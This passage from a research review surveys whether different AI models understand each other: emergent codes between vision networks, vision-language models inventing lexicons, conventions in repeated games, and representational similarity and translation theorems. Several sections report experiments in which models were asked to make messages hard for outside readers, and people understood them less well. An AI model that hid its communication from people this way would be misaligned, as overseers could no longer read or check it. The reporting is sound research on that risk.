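On familiar objects, pairs with different architectures did as well as pairs with the same one, except when each message was limited to 16 numbers, where they scored 95.3 per cent against 99.3. The gap was larger on kinds of images the networks had not seen in training, which included trees and human professions. On photographs of faces, pairs with the same network scored 98.1 per cent and pairs with different networks scored 48.1. One likely reason is that two copies of a network pick up the same details in an unfamiliar image, so their code can work for details that never mattered in training.

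A newcomer could also learn an existing code. Mahaut and colleagues added a new network to a group, froze the other networks' layers and trained only the newcomer's. With messages of 64 numbers, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, faster than a whole group could develop a code from scratch. Four further networks passed 95 per cent after one pass through the training images.

All of this is acquired intelligibility, since every network trained on the messages it had to understand. The separately trained pairs suggest what would happen at first contact. Mahaut and colleagues found that messages from different pairs' senders about the same image differed about as much as one sender's messages about different images. A receiver from one pair would therefore probably fail to understand a sender from another, although comparing messages is less direct than a cross-play test.

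The way the receiver chooses explains why the codes drift apart. It compares only the angle between the message m and each image's list r, and rotating both by the same rotation Q leaves that angle unchanged:

cos(Qm, Qr) = cos(m, r)

Every rotated version of a good code works equally well, so nothing leads two separately trained pairs to the same one. But when all seven networks trained as a group, their senders converged on similar messages for each image.

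### Language models that make up words

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can invent a code without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested four that differ in training data, tokenizer and size: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B, Mistral's Pixtral-12B and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Each result covers 300 rounds, with ten images per round. The images were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple solids.

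In each round, the sender looked at the ten images, wrote a lexicon of invented terms with their meanings, and used it to describe the target in a few words. In the shared condition, the receiver got the sender's lexicon. In the separate condition, the receiver wrote its own lexicon for the same images and used that to interpret the message.

Carmeli and colleagues tried one variant that aimed only for short messages and another that also aimed to make them hard for an outside reader to follow. GPT-4o's short words were often readable compounds, such as "Burgloaf" and "Cozycorner". When it was limited to one word per image, it made up some words, including "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", without being told to.

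For the hard-to-read variant, they tested three of the models in mixed pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with separate lexicons and then with a shared one, averaged here over the three kinds of image. Chance is 10 per cent.

| | GPT-4o receives | Qwen receives | Pixtral receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sends | 62 / 93 | 26 / 83 | 17 / 71 |
| Qwen sends | 32 / 51 | 46 / 54 | 18 / 35 |
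| Pixtral sends | 21 / 51 | 21 / 70 | 58 / 66 |

With separate lexicons, each model did best with a copy of itself. Two copies of GPT-4o beat the best mixed pair by about 30 points on average. Sharing the lexicon narrowed the gap, and some mixed pairs did better than same-model pairs. On photographs, for example, Qwen chose correctly from Pixtral's messages 81 per cent of the time, while Pixtral did so 72 per cent of the time.

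The baseline is an outside reader, which is the same model as the receiver but has no lexicon. Without a lexicon, GPT-4o found the target in 42 per cent of messages from a copy of itself, so the code was far from private. With its own lexicon, it found the target in 62 per cent. In the same test, Qwen and Pixtral gained 26 and 43 points respectively from their lexicons. When the sender and receiver were different models, the receiver's lexicon changed the score by between −2 and +7 points. Different models therefore understood little of each other's codes at first contact, and what they did understand came mostly from recognisable pieces of ordinary language.

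Pixtral's scores may be unreliable. When it described flags to a copy of itself in up to five ordinary words, the copy did no better than chance, and Carmeli and colleagues suspect a fault in their own implementation.

### People as receivers

Fifteen people also played the game with GPT-4o's descriptions of artificial flags. Neither they nor the models in this comparison had the lexicon. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

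| GPT-4o's description | People | GPT-4o | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, up to five words | 85 | 97 | 80 |
| One invented word | 43 | 71 | 47 |
| Hard-to-read variant, up to five words | 31 | 53 | 33 |

Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop language that they understand better than people do. That was true when GPT-4o read language invented by GPT-4o, but the average model did about as well as the average person. Some of GPT-4o's lead comes from being better at the game, since it was already 12 points ahead with ordinary descriptions. Its lead grew to 28 points with invented words and 22 with the hard-to-read variant. That increase is a better measure than the full lead of the advantage the code gave the model over people.

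### Where the same-model advantage comes from

Differences in general ability cannot explain the advantage. With separate lexicons, the models' average scores as sender and receiver alone predict 40 per cent for two copies of GPT-4o, 30 for Qwen and 31 for Pixtral. The actual scores are 22, 17 and 27 points higher. With a shared lexicon, the gaps shrink to 9, 2 and 10 points.

Carmeli and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar architecture and training, but a simpler explanation is that the copies wrote the same lexicon. The experiments ran at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most probable next token, so two copies with the same input should write the same text. In one printed example, two copies of Qwen separately produced the same invented term for every colour, shape and arrangement. When the lexicons match like this, the "separate" condition is nearly the same as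 the "shared" one. This fits Pixtral's scores on photographs, which were 71 per cent with separate lexicons and 72 with a shared one. GPT-4o gained 31 points from sharing, so its copies presumably wrote lexicons that differed more.

Models can coordinate in this way without any message at all. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked more than 20 models to choose from a list of options and measured how often two of them made the same choice:

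coordination index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1), summed over the options j

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If nine of ten players choose the same option, the index is 9 × 8 / (10 × 9), or 80 per cent. Models from one family matched more often than models from a mixture of families, and Aharon and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the single-family models' answers. Two models with the same habits can choose the same word for the same reason.

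The brief variant shows why a comparison with ordinary language also matters. When GPT-4o described photographs with one invented word and the models had separate lexicons, a copy scored 98 per cent and Qwen 31. With one ordinary word, the scores were 94 and 29, so the gap was almost as large without a lexicon. With invented words instead of ordinary ones, the gap grew from 12 to 20 points on flags and shrank from 8 to 5 on the computer-generated scenes.

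The two members of a same-model pair have the same architecture, training data, tokenizer and weights, while those of a mixed pair may differ in all of them. The experiment therefore can't tell which of these matters. A better one would begin by letting each copy choose its words with some randomness. If the score then fell to the outside reader's level, the copies had succeeded only by writing identical lexicons. If it stayed high, researchers could change one thing at a time:

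- Two models with the same design and data but different starting weights would show whether the exact weights matter.
- Models with the same design but different data would show the effect of training data.
- Models with different designs and the same data would show the effect of architecture.

Each comparison would also need models of similar ability, or at least the correction for sender and receiver averages. Training such models from scratch is expensive, which may be why nobody in these studies did it. The vision networks come closest, because six of the seven had been trained on the same images. Architecture made little difference once those networks had trained together, but training together also gave them a chance to learn each other's code, which the language models did not have.

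### Conventions from repeated conversation

People who play the game repeatedly develop conventions. A first description such as "the one that looks like a dinosaur with an orange back" soon becomes "the dinosaur". *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and people paired with GPT-5. The partners took turns describing ten abstract figures to each other over 50 rounds, and learned after each round whether the choice was right.

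Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56 per cent correct in the first ten rounds to 99 per cent, while their messages shortened only from 58 words to 56. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent and cut their messages from 20 words to 6. People paired with GPT-5 started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70. Telling GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made its messages as brief as people's, but people paired with it still did worse than people paired with each other. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting the figures.

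The two copies also reused each other's wording more than people did. But Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, show that such overlap is poor evidence of a convention. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a similar game, then made artificial pairs by matching descriptions of the same figure from different pairs at a similar point in the game. Wording overlapped as much in the artificial pairs, whose speakers had never exchanged a message, as it did between real partners. Among people, it overlapped clearly more between real partners. Copies of GPT-5 seem to describe a figure alike because they are the same model.

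This does not explain the rise from 56 to 99 per cent, which must come from something that happened during the session. The copies may have used feedback to learn which figure each stock description referred to, without agreeing on any new terms. The result may also depend on the set-up, since Jones and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which model pairs became less accurate over time.

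Models shorten their messages when training rewards it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models as speakers in simulated games with other models, rewarding both success and brevity. When the trained models then played with human listeners, their messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter over a game, while success rose by 16 per cent. People could therefore still follow the code that emerged under this pressure.

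### Groups of different models

Larger groups can settle on a common name without anyone in charge. In the naming game, two agents at a time each propose a name and succeed if the names match. Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of language models reach a shared name this way. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply reproduce what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups favoured certain names even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. This is evidence that interaction had an effect, but the models may still have recognised the game.

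In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of one family. Each model started with its own meaningless label. At every step, one agent said a label and another added it to a memory of the last 20 it had heard. In all seven families, the group most often ended up with the strongest model's label. Groups that included Google's largest Gemma 4 model adopted its label in 78 per cent of games, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

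Stronger models seem to win because they use the most common label in their memory more often than it appears there. If 12 of 20 remembered labels are the same, one model might use that label 60 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The second model keeps its label for longer, and the others see it more often. Minegishi and colleagues found no clear winner among three models of similar size from Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, which won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time.

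These groups include models from different families, but their task tests agreement more than comprehension. Every agent's prompt lists all the labels, and the labels refer to nothing, so a model can adopt another's label without understanding anything by it. If a group first agreed on names for several different images, a referential game would then test whether each model could use those names to pick out the right image.

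## How similar the internal representations of different models are

Copies of one model often chose the same words in these games because they share all their weights. Models from different families share no weights, but they may still have high representational similarity, meaning that they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. This might help explain why they understand each other's text so easily, but in 2026 several groups disagreed about how similar their representations are.

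### Comparing networks of different sizes

An experimenter cannot compare two models' activations number by number if the lists differ in length. But the experimenter can give both models the same 100 sentences and measure how close the activations for each pair of sentences are within each model. This produces a 100-by-100 table for each model, and the two tables are easy to compare because they are the same size.

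Centered kernel alignment (CKA), introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), uses the whole table. First, subtract the model's average activations from those for each input. The entry for inputs i and j is then the dot product of their activations, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. With K̄ and L̄ as the two models' tables:

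CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

Here ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in K̄ and L̄, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of ⟨K̄, K̄⟩. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most of the table and looks only at which inputs are closest to each other:

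mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over the n inputs i

N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs whose representations in model A are closest to that of input i, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for model B. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over the inputs.

In the invented example below, model A represents each of six words with one number and model B with two. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

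| Word | Activation in A | Activations in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | (0, 0) | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | (1, 0) | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | (4, 3) | dog, cat | cart, dog | 1 |
| cart | 7 | (5, 3) | car, bus | horse, car | 1 |
| car | 9 | (8, 0) | bus, cart | bus, cart | 2 |
| bus | 10 | (9, 0) | car, cart | car, cart | 2 |

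The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. If model B's words were shuffled at random, each of A's neighbours would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being among B's, which is 2/5 or 0.40. The models' CKA is 0.94. Both models place animals at one end and vehicles at the other, and CKA mostly reflects this broad pattern, so their disagreement about "horse" and "cart" has little effect on it.

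### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph and its caption are both shadows of the same event, so a model that learns enough from either should represent the event in much the same way.

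"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which rules out many of the unusual ones.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training data and objectives. They grouped the models by how well they did on a range of vision tasks, and found that models in the stronger groups had more similar internal representations.

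The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. This is a demanding test because the vision model received only the images and the language model only the captions. They checked whether each image-caption pair had the same neighbours in both models, and found more overlap when the language model was better.

But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is still clearly above chance, which is about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise. They also accept that some information exists in only one medium, since it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Some convergence may also come from researchers, who often try to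 make models reason like people.

### Scores that rise with model size

The trend could also be partly an artefact, because larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes.

One is width, the number of activations per input. A model with enough activations could place all six words at equal distances from each other. If two models did this, their tables would match perfectly however the words were shuffled, and CKA would be 1 even though neither table would show which words belong together. Random points in a space with many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so wide models tend towards this case.

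The average CKA after random shuffling has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use in their own analysis:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary. In the six-word example, P is 1 for model A and about 1.35 for model B, so the chance level is 0.23. For random activations with d numbers per input, the chance level is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 activations per input, two unrelated sets of random numbers would score about 0.8. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level for nearest neighbours depends only on k and n.

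Comparing models with many layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance results is usually larger than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, compute the highest score over all pairs of layers again, and repeat this many times. The threshold is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. Then:

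calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

An observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.20/0.70, or 0.29.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. All the vision models were transformers, and the language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, which is still a trend, though a much weaker one. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs they represent as near each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

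### Neighbours and distances

CKA covers all the inputs and depends on how far apart they are, while the nearest-neighbour score covers only close inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both the scale and the use of distances at once, so the fall in CKA may be due to distances rather than the global scale.

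To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, with n − 1 links for n inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the six-word example, both trees link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to cart, cart to car and car to bus. The overlap is therefore 5 out of 5, even though the link from horse to cart is the longest in model A and one of the three shortest in model B.

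On the same 204 pairs, the overlap between trees, like that between neighbours, remained after calibration and generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the corresponding distance differed between the two models. When a 10 per cent difference cut the weight to 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39.2 per cent of its original value and the tree score 34.9 per cent. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but stricter penalties also flattened their rise with model size. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

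Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree adds much. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up four of the five links in model A's tree. In real vision and language models, they made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so the evidence for global convergence from trees is mostly evidence about nearest neighbours. The remaining shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size.

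### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold is the highest score among shuffled results from all pairs of layers, so it mostly reflects the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the two models really match. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.20 and a larger one scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.40, calibration changes their scores to 0.38 and 0.33, reversing their order.

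They tested this on four families of language models, again paired with vision transformers. The figures are rank correlations between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision transformer over all pairs of layers.

| Family (billions of weights) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1) | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 (7 to 30) | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 to 13) | 0.88 | 0.18 |
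| Pythia (0.07 to 6.9) | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. The trend remained in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

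This weakens the case against global convergence more than it supports the case for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Taking the maximum first can't be the whole explanation, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a reversal Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Their results also depend on limiting extreme activations before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the network changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours, even though the neighbour trend had persisted after every calibration.

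### Larger test sets

In a set as small as 1,024 images, two models may agree on the closest match to a photograph of a car only because there are no better candidates. In a larger set, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption that names the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The two models' overlap on the ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. On the larger sets, the overlap between two language models or two vision models was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

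The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the set, always covering the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, agreement with vision models stopped rising with ability as measured by reasoning and knowledge tests.

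Shi and colleagues reply that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so using the larger set tests agreement on finer detail. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, and the two groups disagree mainly about whether convergence requires agreement on fine detail.

All four of these later studies find that vision and language models share neighbours more often than chance, at least at the scale of broad categories, but none finds that the models share a full set of distances. Shi and colleagues tried to convert one model's distances into the other's with a flexible curve, but it fitted hardly any better than a straight line, so the mismatch is not just a difference in how the models scale the same distances.

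### Language models layer by layer

Comparisons between language models are more relevant to communication in text, and these models resemble each other much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of images and correlated their lists of distances. For images of the same kind of object, the correlations between models from different families ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

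The effect of test set size also depends on how different the models are. Shi and colleagues found that as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the overlap between neighbours hardly changed for Pythia-410M models that differ only in their random seeds. It fell noticeably for pairs of different vision models, and most for pairs of a vision model and a language model.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion weights each. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts, recorded the last token's activations at the end of each layer, and used them to find each text's ten nearest neighbours. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another.

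For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The neighbours included news about a Swedish prosecutor and a quiz about a baking show. These seem unrelated, but many of the texts end with a request to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of Llama, all ten neighbours were different, and six of them were also neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma.

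In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers, and this held in a statistical test that allowed for the resemblance between adjacent layers. When one model had many more layers than the other, the early layers matched almost one to one, and the smaller model seemed to compress the middle ones. A shared tendency to respond to obvious features of a text can't fully explain the similarity, because the features that matter change from layer to layer in a similar order in different models.

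The measured similarity between models' representations depends on the input. It was weak when one model read English passages and the other read German translations. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, which had extra training in following instructions, had similar representations at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on instructions.

Wolfram and Schein describe the 24 models as architecturally different, but all are transformers and probably learned from much of the same public web. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of design from that of data. Wolfram and Schein cite one comparison across architectures, in which Junxuan Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model, were also more alike at similar depths.

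### Similarity without comprehension

Even a perfect similarity score does not mean that one model can use another's activations. If model B in the six-word example had a twin that stored its two numbers in reverse order, "horse" would be (3, 4) instead of (4, 3). All the distances would be the same, and both measures would give 1. But the next layer of model B only works with the numbers in their original order, so it would process every word from the twin incorrectly.

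Models can also behave identically with different internals. If h is a model's list of activations and W the weights that turn them into an output, then for any change V that can be undone:

W h = (W V⁻¹)(V h)

Doubling one activation in a model and halving the weight applied to it leaves the output unchanged, but changes the distances between the model's representations of different inputs. Shi and colleagues observed this in small linear networks that learned to reproduce their input. They simulated training on unlimited data, which should lead every network to the same function. Without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs of networks matched within the set tolerance on neighbours, distances or the similarity measure CKA. Adding weight decay made them match reliably. Koepke and colleagues also cite two experiments in which networks continued to behave alike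 although their internal representations did not align.

A model can use text from another model whose internal representations are quite different, because it computes its own activations from the text and never receives the other model's.

A similarity score also does not show what the shared structure represents. Llama and Gemma may both have grouped the web texts by mentions of Twitter, by a link at the end, or by either one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlated activations cannot resolve it. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in a task.

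Model stitching tests, to some extent, whether one network can use another's internal representations. It joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. As Huh and colleagues recount, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers of image networks were easier to exchange in this way than later ones. The receiving network has to use the other's activations to get the answer right, but the joining layer has learned from both networks, so a good result shows acquired intelligibility. Moschella and colleagues later managed without a trained joining layer by describing each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs. They combined an encoder trained on one language with a decoder trained on another.

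## When one model's concepts can be translated into another's

Similarity scores compare two models on inputs an experimenter chooses. A few mathematical results go further and guarantee that, under certain conditions, one model's representations can be derived from another's.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some data but explain it with different hidden variables. A hidden variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain data but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin when only the tosses are visible. Alice's variable can be translated into Bob's terms if it is a function of his, meaning that the value of his variable always determines the value of hers. Identical predictions don't guarantee this, because two theories can predict all the same observations and still have completely different internal structures.

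Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out what Alice's variable must be like for the translation to exist whatever variable Bob uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

They split the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions on a hidden variable Λ:

- Mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
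- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Measuring either of two distant regions is enough to determine it, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

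The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each uses a variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To see why redundancy is enough, we can fix the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. If each could be "high" or "low", independence would sometimes make one high and the other low, which is impossible. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

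Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use X₁ as his variable. This satisfies mediation, since X₁ gives no further information once it is known. A guarantee that holds for any variable Bob might use must hold for this one, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's variable. By the same argument, X₂ alone must determine it too.

Bob's variable doesn't have to satisfy redundancy, so the translation may work in only one direction. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

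### Long and short batches of coin tosses

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Bob's variable is the coin's exact bias, and Alice's is whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. Alice's variable nearly satisfies redundancy, because the first batch determines it and the second batch usually has the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half.

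The theorem tolerates such errors:

uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The mediation error measures how far the two parts are from being independent given Bob's variable, and the redundancy error is the most uncertainty that either part alone leaves about Alice's variable. Here the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is about 0.04 bits, so Bob's variable almost determines Alice's.

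Redundancy fails when each batch is a single toss. The two tosses match with probability 2/3, so knowing the second reduces uncertainty about the first only from 1 bit to 0.918 bits. The limit becomes 1.84 bits, which is too loose to guarantee anything about a variable that contains only 1 bit. Even knowing the exact bias leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a single toss. The redundancy error shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch length, and is about 0.18 bits for batches of 100.

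Alice's variable, however, does not determine Bob's, because "mostly heads" fits both a bias of 0.6 and a bias of 0.9. It also fails mediation, because the next batch can be predicted better from a count of 900 heads in one batch than from "mostly heads".

### Natural latents are usually approximate

Wentworth and Lorell also describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), finds that the approximation never becomes perfect, because the second batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias however long the batches are. The second batch doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. For a coin, a batch of 1,000 tosses provides about 4.4 bits about the bias, so the missing half bit is small by comparison.

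A little noise can also destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces the second observer's bit 1 per cent of the time, the observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but the observers can no longer each compute an informative variable that is certain to match the other's.

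When two observations have a joint normal distribution and are nearly identical, the best compromise between mediation and redundancy leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit in each condition. This is small compared with the many bits such observations can share. Loosely related observations share much less, so the errors may outweigh the benefit of a common concept.

These calculations allow Λ to contain some randomness, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses variables that each part of the data determines, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a random natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw. The question was still open in July 2026.

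### Networks with identical predictions

A result about identifiability applies more directly to neural networks. A representation is identifiable if a model's predictions determine it, up to some specified kind of change. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of this form:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all possible outputs y′

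In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, y is the next token, f(x) is the list of activations just before the output, and g(y) is a list of weights for that token. The dot stands for the dot product, as in CKA. Comparing two tokens, a and b, removes the sum:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

If two models give every token the same probability, the left-hand side is the same for both. Suppose each represents the text with a single number, and g(a) − g(b) is 2 in one model and 4 in the other. Then 2f(x) in the first always equals 4f(x) in the second, so the second model's number is always half the first's. With M numbers, M suitable comparisons give M equations, and solving them yields one matrix A that converts every representation:

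f′(x) = A f(x)

Roeder and colleagues' theorem implies that a change to the last layer's activations leaves the output the same only if the change is linear and the next weights undo it.

The theorem requires the outputs to vary enough that the M equations are independent, which takes at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer activations in its last layer, so this condition is easy to satisfy. But both models must also have the same number of last-layer activations and assign probabilities to the same set of outputs. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

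Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes, all using the same tokenizer, on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were much closer to being linear transformations of each other than three earlier layers were. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it isn't a strict test because the models differ in width and don't make identical predictions.

### Nearly identical predictions are not enough

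Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models of the same form can have arbitrarily close predictions, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while their last-layer representations remain far from linearly related.

This is because the divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one image classifier labels a picture "truck" with probability 0.9998, "car" with 0.00019 and "horse" with 0.00001, and another swaps the probabilities for "car" and "horse". The divergence between them is only about 0.0005. But the representation depends on the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio of "car" to "horse" is 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second.

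Nielsen and colleagues use this gap in their proof. They take a model in which each label has its own direction, with inputs near the direction of the correct label, and build a second model by swapping the labels' positions. Lengthening the label vectors pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models. In a simulation, this reduced the divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of their linear similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed near 0.001.

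A similar exchange appeared in two image classifiers of the same design, trained separately on the same ten kinds of object. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifiers' linear similarity was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the classifiers' predictions differed noticeably, with a divergence of about 1.1, although their error levels were similar. Each classifier also had to represent an image with just two numbers, far fewer than ordinary models use.

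Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance, based on how differences in log probability vary, so that unlikely outputs count too. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations in the last layer. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for the two classifiers, whose distance was about 1.55. It would be about 0.0001 for a last layer with 4,096 activations.

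In simulations with small networks, the predictions and representations of wider networks were more similar to each other. Similarity in practice may therefore come more from how large networks learn than from their matching predictions.

### The same weakness in natural latents

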